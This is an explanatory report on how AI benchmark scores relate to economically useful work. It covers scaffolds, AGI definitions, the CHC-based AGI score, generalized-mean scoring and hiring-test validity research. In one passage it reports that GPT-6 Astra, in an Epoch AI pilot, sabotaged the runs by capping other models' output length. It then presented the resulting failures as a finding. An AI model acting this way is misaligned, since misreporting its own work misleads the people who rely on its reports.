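# Cognitive Benchmark Scores and the Economic Usefulness of AI, Including Physical Work

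## Test scores, useful work and the difference between them

AI companies and outside evaluators mostly describe a system's abilities by its scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Many of the best-known ones are cognitive benchmarks, which test knowledge, reasoning, memory or perception and require no physical action. In late 2026 the strongest systems score near the ceiling on many of these tests. The same systems complete a much smaller share of paid professional projects to a standard that a client would accept, and much paid work requires physical action. Anyone who forecasts automation has to decide how much a high score implies about economic usefulness, because scores are available within days of a system's release and economic results take years.

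### What a benchmark measures

For years test makers followed one formula, described in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The tasks are text only and easy to grade, and human experts can do them in several hours. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is the standard example. Its questions are multiple choice, so a program can grade the answers in seconds and two laboratories can run the same test and compare results.

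A program can only mark an answer against a key or rule that someone wrote beforehand, and much of what a manager or client judges has no key. A plain accuracy score also treats a wrong answer the same as a blank one. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models for the accuracy of its factual knowledge. The same page gives the model a hallucination rate of 59%, a measure of how readily it guesses when it does not know the answer. Wrong guesses don't lower its accuracy score any more than blanks would, but they may cause problems for an employer who acts on them.

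Benchmarks can also saturate quickly, meaning that the top systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. In early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was scoring below 10% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. By September, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 97.6% for that model.

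The economy has not moved at anything like that speed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, three Epoch AI staff, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), partly blame the tests. Test makers often set the difficulty to separate new AI systems from older ones, without using human workers as a reference point. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train a system to the test, much as a school drills its pupils for a college entrance exam.

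### Models and agents

A model is a trained network that takes in text or images and returns text, which is enough to answer GPQA questions. Most office work takes many steps, so developers build agents for it. An agent is a model that acts repeatedly, using tools such as a browser, a spreadsheet or a command line. The software that gives the model these tools is called a scaffold, or harness. It sends the model a goal and the current state of the screen or files, carries out the action the model chooses, and returns the result. This cycle repeats until the work is finished or the budget runs out.

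A score therefore depends on both the model and its scaffold, and the scaffold can make a large difference. ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to infer the rules and goals by playing. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports two results for the model. It scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which lets it carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With an OpenAI adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between calls, it scored 99.9%.

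The technology outlet TNW examined the runs in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With reasoning effort set to none, the model still scored 96.7% using the adapter, about 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard scaffold. The near-perfect run was also cheaper, at $18,817 against about $26,000. Many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that the older figure came from the standard scaffold. OpenAI had already tripled Sol's score in July by retaining its reasoning and letting it compress its own history when memory filled up (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

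OpenAI says these settings better match how the model performs in real use, which is a fair defence because a customer buys the whole agent. But some test scores may depend on a scaffold that the customer does not run, and a better scaffold might fix some failures at work tasks.

### What "economically useful" can mean

The phrase covers at least four outcomes, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

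The smallest unit of useful work is a task done acceptably. Hong and colleagues tested AI on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, their own workplace, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They marked the output by the standards they expect of an employee. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because they would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models, so anyone who trusted the write-up would have been worse off than with no write-up.

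Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard either, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability. Models do meet the standard on some single tasks, though. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, and the institute now partly automates that step.

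Automation here means the system does the task and the person is no longer involved. Assistance leaves the person responsible for the task but gives them less to do or a better starting point. Assistance is the usual case so far. Polling cited in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) found that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

The next outcome up is higher worker productivity, or output per hour of work. Suppose a designer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on charts, and AI cuts that to 5. The same week's output now takes 35 hours, a productivity gain of about 14%. If checking and repairing the charts takes 4 of the 5 hours saved, the gain falls below 3%, even though the AI's chart-making score is the same.

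Replacing a job takes much more than completing a narrow task with a clear end, such as fixing a bug or writing a report, because a job combines many tasks, some of which nobody has written down. Epoch AI mentions a café that an AI agent owns and operates. Running it is a full job, and a fixed set of test items captures little of that work.

The last step is a larger economy, meaning more goods and services in total. Faster workers add to that total only if their extra capacity goes into something people want and the other inputs to production keep pace. For example, a firm that designs buildings twice as quickly won't get twice as many built unless there are enough workers to pour the concrete.

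### Two families of AGI definition

The same split appears in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. People disagree about which abilities count.

Cognitive definitions count a system as AGI when it matches a person's mental abilities, such as reasoning, memory, knowledge and perception. One recent attempt to quantify this takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. These definitions usually leave out physical ability, and they do not directly mention pay, employers or output.

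Economic definitions of AGI are based on work. The best known is in OpenAI's Charter, a public statement of the company's mission: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Franzen (2026) quoted it in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* when GPT-6 Astra came out. "Highly autonomous" excludes systems that only assist, and "outperform" requires more than parity. "Most" could be measured in tasks, hours or wages, and whether a system qualifies could depend on which is used. "Economically valuable work" includes nursing, cooking and roofing unless someone narrows it, so a system without a body would have to outperform humans at nearly all other work.

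A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. It could match people on every mental test and still fail at jobs that require physical work or knowledge of how a particular office runs. A system with a poor memory might still do a great deal of paid work if its scaffold stored the information it needed.

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Yet TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that the launch materials left out GDPval, the benchmark OpenAI built to measure such work.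 The score table OpenAI published compares Astra with rival models but not with human workers, so it can show that Astra beats other AI systems but not that it meets the Charter's definition.

### One model's scores side by side

That table is still the handiest illustration of the gap because it shows one model's results on both cognitive and work-like tests. The selection below adds a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The GPT-6 Astra figures are OpenAI's. The Fable 5.2 figures come from Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, except the ARC-AGI-3 score, which comes from ARC Prize's leaderboard, *Results*. A dash means that neither source has a figure for that test.

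| Test | What it asks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions, multiple choice | 96.0% | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games without instructions | 99.9% (OpenAI's adapter) | 97.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Difficult questions from many disciplines | 57.2% | 74.2% |
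| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Internal data science tasks | Data science assignments set in-house by OpenAI | 40.9% | – |
| OSWorld, offline set | Operating a computer's software | 72.6% (version 2.0) | 89.3% (version 2.1) |

The difference between GPT-6 Astra's scores of about 98% at thinking and about 50% at working doesn't measure a gap in ability, because percentages on different tests share no scale. Someone who guesses at random on GPQA gets about 25%, while random clicking on OSWorld would score close to zero. OSWorld's figure also includes partial credit for unfinished tasks. A full score on GPQA means only that every answer matched the key, whereas a full score on Epoch AI's staff tasks would mean that the institute could hand that work over to the model.

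The same model can score differently on two versions of one test. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in OpenAI's table and 79.5% on OSWorld 2.1 in Anthropic's. Subtracting an AutomationBench score from a GPQA score does not give a meaningful result, because the two tests measure different things.

The contrast also depends on which rows of the table are compared. GPT-6 Astra scores lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of knowledge and reasoning, than on OSWorld. It scores 95.9% on BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test that OpenAI lists under professional work. Across the full table, then, the model does not consistently do better on tests of thinking than on tests of work. Some of the contrast probably reflects how recently each test appeared and how hard its makers chose to make it.

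A more modest conclusion is still well supported despite these objections. A model can score nearly perfectly on some difficult cognitive tests and still fail a large part of a set of business workflows. It can also score just 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, as GPT-6 Astra does in Anthropic's table, and nobody could have worked out either result from the GPQA row.

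Scores on work-like tests are also rising. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the AutomationBench score rose from 31.4% to 51.4%, while the Humanity's Last Exam score rose less, from 65.6% to 74.2%. The low scores in September's table therefore don't show a lasting limit on AI. Progress is uneven even within one kind of work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index, but the same on its index for coding agents.

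These percentages also leave out time and money, which a business would ask about early on. In OpenAI's simulated timings, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld task and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 75. For a firm that pays for waiting time, that difference could easily matter more than the 7 points between their scores. Brockman told reporters at the launch that buyers want to know the price per task, because an expensive model that gets a workflow right the first time can cost less than a cheap one that needs dozens of retries.

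A forecast of economic growth based on benchmark scores relies on several separate assumptions. The test has to measure the ability it is named for, and that ability has to predict performance on paid work. The system then has to finish whole tasks to a standard someone will pay for, and it has to save workers more time than they spend checking its output. If the work is physical, a robot has to do it, or a person still must. Finally, the gains have to add up across an economy where only some work speeds up, which depends on how easily that work can replace the rest.

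## How a cognitive AGI score is built

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is much more specific than most cognitive definitions of AGI about what would count as matching a person. It defines AGI as an AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, lists the tests it would have to pass, and adds up the passes into a score out of 100%. Its 33 authors include the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human abilities behind the test list. Because the paper publishes many of its pass marks, a reader can trace much of the score back to particular tests and see where somebody had to make a judgement.

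### Where the ten domains come from

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory came out of factor analysis, a statistical method that psychologists have applied to mental tests for more than a century. They give many people many tests and look at which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on general knowledge tests, but less reliably on tests of mentally rotating shapes, then the vocabulary and general knowledge tests probably draw on a shared ability.

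Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence (reasoning in unfamiliar situations) from crystallized intelligence (learned knowledge and skill). John Horn added more broad abilities. John Carroll surveyed the factor-analytic literature in 1993 and arranged the results in three layers. The lowest layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction and associative memory. The middle layer contains the broad abilities, and the top layer is a single general factor, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do fairly well on the others.

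According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the publishers of almost all major clinical intelligence tests had moved towards CHC designs by the 2000s. The ten domains of the AGI score are adapted from CHC's broad abilities.

### From a test item to a percentage point

Each domain contributes up to 10% to the total, split among narrower abilities, most of them worth between 1% and 4%. The rules for earning those points vary a lot.

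For science, a top mark on an Advanced Placement exam, which American high-school students take, earns 1%. Top marks in two subjects earn 2%, and a third subject adds nothing. The induction test uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test taker finds the missing piece of a pattern. It has two private sets of puzzles, presented both as pictures and in words. In each format, a system below the human median gets nothing, one between the median and the 90th percentile gets 1%, and one at the 90th or above gets 2%.

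A system earns the 2% for visual reasoning only if it scores above 80% on each of five benchmarks, one of which tests whether it can read clock hands. A model that read charts perfectly but scored 79% on clocks would get zero. Avoiding hallucination is worth 4% and requires a hallucination rate below 5% on a set of factual questions, with internet search switched off.

The score mostly counts passes rather than averaging accuracy, so a zero can mean either that a system lacks an ability entirely or that it narrowly missed a pass mark.

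People do the grading by hand because the definition is a list of tasks, not a dataset. Some of the tasks would be hard to automate anyway, such as repeating a sentence in a deeper voice so that it sounds like a question. Where the definition includes an existing benchmark, a good result is usually necessary but not sufficient, and graders are advised to rephrase questions in case a company has trained its model on the test. The definition allows for different graders reaching different totals. This makes the score harder to game than one from a fixed multiple-choice test like GPQA, but also harder to reproduce exactly.

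### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. The maximum in each row is 10%.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
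| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, understanding other minds | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in active attention | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge fluently and without invention | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0% | 4% |
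| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Some versions of the paper put GPT-5's score at 58%, and one has 58% in the abstract but 57% in the discussion. The one-point difference comes from working memory, where the summary table lists 5% but the detailed results add up to 4%: two points for text, one for images and one for combining the senses.

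The authors call profiles like these jagged, meaning that a system is very strong in some abilities and very weak in others. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics but none for remembering information from earlier conversations. The 30-point rise from GPT-4 was also uneven. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it couldn't process images or sound. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve.

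### Why memory storage scores zero

To test storage, a grader tells the AI something and asks about it much later, in a new session. In one task, the AI meets several fictional people, each with a name, an age, a job and a hobby. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, it has to say who the botanist was. In another, a user asks it to always use the Oxford comma. After a week's worth of experience, the grader checks whether it still does so without a reminder.

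GPT-4 and GPT-5 failed because using a model does not change its trained weights. The text of a conversation is held in the context window, which is the text the model can process at one time, and a new session starts without it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia.

Developers can work around the problem with what the paper calls "capability contortions", which use a strength in one area to compensate for a missing ability in another. The main example is a very long context window. If a model can take in an entire codebase at once, its inability to remember the code the next day matters less. Similarly, a search tool can compensate for poor retrieval, because a model that looks up a fact is less likely to invent one.

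The authors think these contortions create a brittle illusion of generality and could mislead people about when AGI will arrive. Long contexts take a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention, and the authors think they won't be enough for tasks that build on days or weeks of experience. They suggest that a real memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model works.

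This argument is more convincing for long jobs than for short ones. Someone who needs a report by this afternoon has little reason to care whether the AI remembers the sources or rereads them. But an employer who spends a month explaining how the office works would care a great deal, because being able to search notes isn't the same as having learned the job.

### How much one zero should cost

Adding up scores from ten domains lets a high score in one make up for a low score in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a total of 90% but a score of zero for memory storage would still be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole cognitive profile along with the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest part, which fits oddly with a score that adds the parts together.

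Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the simple average with a family of averages called generalized means. With *n* domains and scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the formula is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The exponent *p* sets how much a strong domain can compensate for a weak one. At *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores lower the result more. The formula would divide by zero at *p* = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores.

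Fourati uses the 58% version of GPT-5's profile. As fractions of full marks, the domain scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. At *p* = 1, the overall score is their sum, 5.8, divided by ten, which gives 58%. At *p* = 0, it is the tenth root of their product. Because the memory storage score is zero, the overall score is also zero, and it would still be zero with perfect scores in the other nine domains.

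Fourati nevertheless reports 16% for GPT-5 at *p* = 0. He replaces every zero with a tiny positive number to keep the overall score from becoming zero, and a floor of one millionth of full marks gives 16%. A floor of one thousandth would have given 31% and one billionth 8%, so the result depends more on the choice of floor than on GPT-5's performance.

His preferred measure is more robust. It averages the generalized mean over every *p* from −1 to 1, which sharply lowers the score of a system with very uneven domain scores but doesn't penalize one that scores equally in every domain. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. With a true zero in place of the floor, GPT-5 would still get about 22%. The hypothetical amnesiac with perfect marks in nine domains would fall from 90% to about 36%.

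Fourati argues that 24% is the more faithful figure, partly because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This closeness is weak support because it may be a coincidence. The better argument is the general one that a system may be unable to use its other strengths if it can't do one essential thing.

Still, strict averages are very sensitive to how abilities are divided into domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) lists long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability in its summary of CHC theory. If the AGI score also combined them, GPT-5 could be given 20% for the merged domain, the average of its 0% and 40% on the two separate ones. With nine equally weighted domains and the same answers from GPT-5, the ordinary average would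 rise from 58% to 62%, while the geometric mean would rise from zero to 55%.

The pass marks are another problem because many of the zeros inside these domains only show that a system fell short of a threshold, whereas multiplying by zero makes sense if an ability is completely absent. When Fourati also applies geometric means within the domains, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning drops from 70% to 19%, mostly because it failed one card-sorting test worth a single point of the total. For most purposes, the profile is more useful than either summary.

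### Human tests and machine test takers

CHC theory describes how abilities vary between people, but a language model acquires its abilities differently. Jolakoski and colleagues describe Cattell's investment hypothesis that fluid reasoning helps people acquire knowledge. GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for knowledge and zero for on-the-spot reasoning. That profile would be very strange in a person, but it isn't very surprising in a system trained on an enormous amount of text.

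Hendrycks and colleagues start from human abilities because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. They agree that people's scores on reasoning tests strongly predict their scores on other mental tests, and that this correlation may not hold for AI. They therefore give reasoning the same 10% weight as every other ability, and treat Raven's matrices as a test of inductive reasoning rather than of a machine's overall intelligence.

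This addresses the weights better than the groupings. If correlations between human test scores don't carry over to machines, there is no obvious statistical reason to put speech recognition and musical judgement under one heading, or to have ten headings. AI systems' scores on different tests do correlate. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined 591 language models on 12 tests in 2024, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite their work as evidence that capabilities correlate highly with the computing power used in training. If so, a general factor in AI might partly reflect how much developers spend on training.

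*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that comparing different families of models requires separate evidence that the test items mean the same thing for each. It also describes a case where language models' rankings on human psychometric tests did not match rankings based on their behavior in related tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Those tests measure attitudes, not mental ability, so the mismatch is a reason for caution about memory and reasoning scores but doesn't show that they are wrong.

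Another critique, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), considers it a strength of the definition that its authors can't rewrite CHC theory to suit a verdict about AI. But they still had to choose how to adapt the human tests, weight the domains, set the conditions for memory and combine the results. A century of psychology therefore supports the total score less than its name suggests. The individual results are easier to defend, because an AI that can't recall yesterday's conversation, for example, has a real limitation however the test is classified.

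### What the score is not meant to show

Hendrycks and colleagues say the score is about "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that it doesn't directly predict automation or how AI spreads through the economy. They don't claim that it predicts how useful AI is at work, and experiments would be needed to find out whether it does.

Even a score of 100% would mean only that a system matches one highly proficient, well-educated person. It would not imply that the system has the combined knowledge of all such people, or the specialised know-how that employers pay for. A graduate with full marks in all ten domains may not know how to close a company's books. The score also does not measure whether a system can work without supervision, which OpenAI's Charter includes in its definition of AGI.

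The score also leaves out motor skill and touch, although CHC theory includes both. The stated aim is to measure the mind, not the quality of the sensors and moving parts attached to it. A few tasks come close to the physical world. One shows a picture of a suitcase and asks which path the zipper should follow, but a system can answer correctly without closing a suitcase.

"A Definition of AGI" uses a separate category for the economic question, Replacement AI, which performs almost all tasks more effectively and affordably than people and so makes human labour economically obsolete. Unlike AGI as the paper defines it, Replacement AI includes physical tasks and depends on price. A robot that could re-roof a house well but cost ten times as much as a roofing crew would not qualify.

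"A Definition of AGI" also distinguishes AGI from commercial success. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. The paper objects to this because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Another of the paper's categories, Recursive AI, can carry out all of AI research and development without human input. According to the paper, some of these types of AI could arrive before AGI and others after it, so a high AGI score doesn't show whether any of them exists.

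### Since GPT-5

The GPT-5 figures date from October 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, several model generations later. Todd gave no new score in his 2026 post *Do we already have AGI?*. He expected GPT-5.4 in an agentic scaffold to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain.

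Some entries are probably out of date. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which involves working out an unstated rule from feedback. The paper relates that task to ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% even in the standard scaffold. But adaptation counts for only 1% of the total score. Storage counts for 10%, and a new score for it would depend heavily on whether the grader counted a scaffold's saved notes as memory. The paper's rules disable external tools but don't explicitly cover saved notes.

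Later frameworks have changed this design. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC to measure generality, but it includes a sensory and motor domain and scores each domain 0, 0.5 or 1. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) keeps the CHC score to measure a system's cognitive ability and adds a second scale for what the system can reliably do. The ten dimensions of that scale include embodiment and economic throughput.

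The most developed alternative is Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It draws more broadly on psychology and neuroscience and lists a different set of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The first version includes motor control under generation but doesn't cover touch in any detail.

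Burnell and colleagues propose replacing hand-set pass marks with a human comparison group. A representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education would take the same tests as the AI, under the same conditions and with the same tools. The AI would get a percentile for each faculty, so a system at the 60th percentile for attention would have outperformed 60% of the sample. They also want an independent party to check private test items, and would report the uncertainty around each estimate. This should make results more comparable than hand grading does, but the framework is still mostly a plan. The published profiles describe three hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

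Burnell and colleagues would also test the whole system with its built-in tools, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues mostly switch external tools off. The same product might therefore pass a memory test under one framework and fail it under the other. Burnell and colleagues admit that their choice has a drawback, because a model would seem to become more intelligent whenever somebody built better software around it.

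They are about as cautious as Hendrycks and colleagues about economic use. They say a company that plans to deploy a system should test it on the actual workflow, because cognitive tests can't replace that. They expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complicated interactions between people. Experiments still have to show how much each faculty matters for practical work.

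## Whether test scores predict performance at work

Psychologists have studied whether test scores predict people's performance at work since the first decade of the 20th century, because employers want to know which applicants to hire. They measure predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts something outside the test, such as how well someone does a job. They usually express it as a correlation, which is 0 when scores don't help predict performance and 1 when they predict it perfectly.

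Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. A quiz sold as a creativity test might measure vocabulary instead, yet still predict who will write good reports. A benchmark needs construct validity to serve as evidence that a model can reason, and it also needs predictive validity to be used for forecasting automation.

### Cognitive tests and job performance in people

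*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) reviewed 85 years of research and reported a correlation of 0.51 between job performance and general mental ability, which is a person's overall level across cognitive tests. The figure comes from data on more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs and applies to jobs of medium complexity. The correlation was 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 for completely unskilled jobs. Most of the studies used supervisors' ratings to measure performance, so this research contains less direct evidence about output than one might expect.

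Schmidt and Hunter also give a formula for converting a correlation into output. Compared with hiring at random, the expected gain per person hired is

$$\text{gain} = r \times SD \times \bar{z}$$

Here *r* is the test's predictive validity, *SD* is the standard deviation of output between workers, and *z̄* is how far the average hire's test score is above the average applicant's, in standard deviations. In professional and managerial jobs, *SD* is about 48% of average output. If an employer hires the top-scoring half of applicants, *z̄* is about 0.8. With an *r* of 0.51, those employees should produce about 20% more than randomly chosen ones. With an *r* of 0.31, they should produce about 12% more.

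The lower figure is a more recent estimate. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that earlier reviews had considerably overstated how well hiring tests predict performance. The error came from a correction for range restriction. If a firm hires only people who score above 80 out of 100 on a test, its employees' scores fall within a narrow range, and the test looks like a weaker predictor among them than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upward.

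Reviewers mostly estimated the adjustment for a restricted range of scores from studies that tested applicants before hiring, where the restriction can be severe. But about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job. Employers had almost never used the test in question to hire those people, so the range of their scores usually wasn't restricted much. Reviewers applied the large adjustment to these studies anyway. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that they made no adjustment where they had no sound basis for estimating one.

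Some specialists dispute the new figure. Range restriction can matter in studies of current employees too, according to Oh, Le and Roth, and other critics object that the revised estimate doesn't account for job complexity. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, still support using these tests in hiring. But *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) gives a lower figure, 0.22, for studies from the 21st century. One suggested reason is that fewer people now work in manufacturing and more work in teams, so a good employee has to do more than complete tasks quickly and accurately.

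General mental ability also lost its lead over other hiring methods:

| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The methods that best predict performance are mostly specific to the job. In a work sample test, for example, the applicant does a piece of the work while somebody watches. On the 2022 figures, this predicts performance only slightly better than a general ability test, but the gap is wider if the correlation for general ability is 0.22 in modern jobs. Correlations also vary a lot around their averages. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the correlation for general mental ability falls between about 0.13 and 0.49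 in 80% of settings.

A person's score on a cognitive test modestly predicts how well they will do a job, and a test that resembles the job is often a better predictor. If the same holds for AI, a benchmark of office work should be more informative than GPQA to an employer who wants to use AI for office work.

### Why a model is a different kind of test taker

A correlation between test scores and job performance can only reflect traits that vary among the people studied. Everyone in the hiring studies had a body, remembered the previous day and had been learning since birth. An accounting test doesn't need to measure whether applicants can remember a client's name for a few days, because nearly all applicants can. A model can get the same score without having that ability, and the hiring studies included no test takers like it.

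The difference matters most for learning. Schmidt and Hunter found that general mental ability was the best available predictor of how much people learn on the job and in training, though as of Sackett and colleagues' 2023 paper, nobody had rechecked the training figures for the range restriction error. An employer who hires a high-scoring applicant therefore probably benefits partly from what that person will learn over the next year. GPT-5's reasoning score can't predict learning in the same way, because the model keeps no new memories between sessions unless a scaffold stores them.

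Psychologists also distinguish maximum performance, which people reach for a short time under observation, from typical performance over months. Sackett and colleagues expect cognitive ability to predict maximum performance better. A similar gap arises with AI models when a developer reports results at the highest reasoning setting and a customer runs a cheaper one.

In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham points out that a person who does well on one task will often do well on another, and asks whether the same is true of AI systems. He says researchers could test this by keeping two very different benchmarks secret, such as one for routine temp work and one for video games, and seeing whether models improve on both at the same time. He admits that a laboratory might still happen to have bought training tasks that resemble one of the hidden tests.

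### What factor analysis finds in benchmark scores

Several researchers have applied factor analysis to AI, treating models as the test takers and whole benchmarks as the test questions. One factor is enough to explain the scores if every model that is good at chemistry is also good at coding and at reading long documents. Explaining them would take at least two factors if some models were good at office work but poor at science, and others were the reverse.

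A single factor explains much of the variation in models' test scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) summarises the earlier studies. Across the 591 models that Ilić and Gignac examined, the average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the general factor had a correlation of about 0.6 with model size, measured by number of parameters. Kearns (2026) examined a public leaderboard of open models and found one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tests had in common. When he subtracted the part of each score that a model's scale would predict, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so scale accounted for some of the agreement but not most of it.

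Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for why scores on different benchmarks are correlated. Models may have a general ability, a bit like IQ in people. Or companies may simply work on many areas before every release, for instance by buying training data for each one, so that all the scores go up together for unrelated reasons. If there is a general ability, a high score on tested subjects is evidence about a job that nobody has tested. It's much weaker evidence if companies are improving one area at a time, because models may not have improved at all at a job that no company has worked on.

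Zhu's own study asks whether tests of paid work measure something different from the academic tests. He used a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from July 6, 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out. It contains 421 usable model configurations (the same model at two reasoning settings counts twice) and twelve benchmarks. Eight test knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction following. The other four are economic:

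- *GDPval* (2025), which has professional tasks from 44 occupations
- Terminal-Bench, in which an agent works through a computer's command line
- τ²-Bench, in which an agent uses tools while talking to a simulated user
- τ³-Banking, which covers banking workflows

Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve, and the main results depend on those 96.

Zhu decided in advance to keep a factor only if it was larger than would normally turn up in random data of the same size. Only one factor passed, with or without an adjustment for release date, so the economic tests did not form a factor of their own. When he extracted three factors anyway, the economic tests did group together. GDPval had a loading of 0.84 on their shared factor, which is a strong link, and GPQA had a loading of 0.01. But the three factors were strongly correlated, and a difficult coding test that Zhu hadn't classed as economic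 had a loading of 0.82 on the same factor. The sample is too small to establish whether the economic tests form a separate factor, and Zhu presents the grouping as exploratory.

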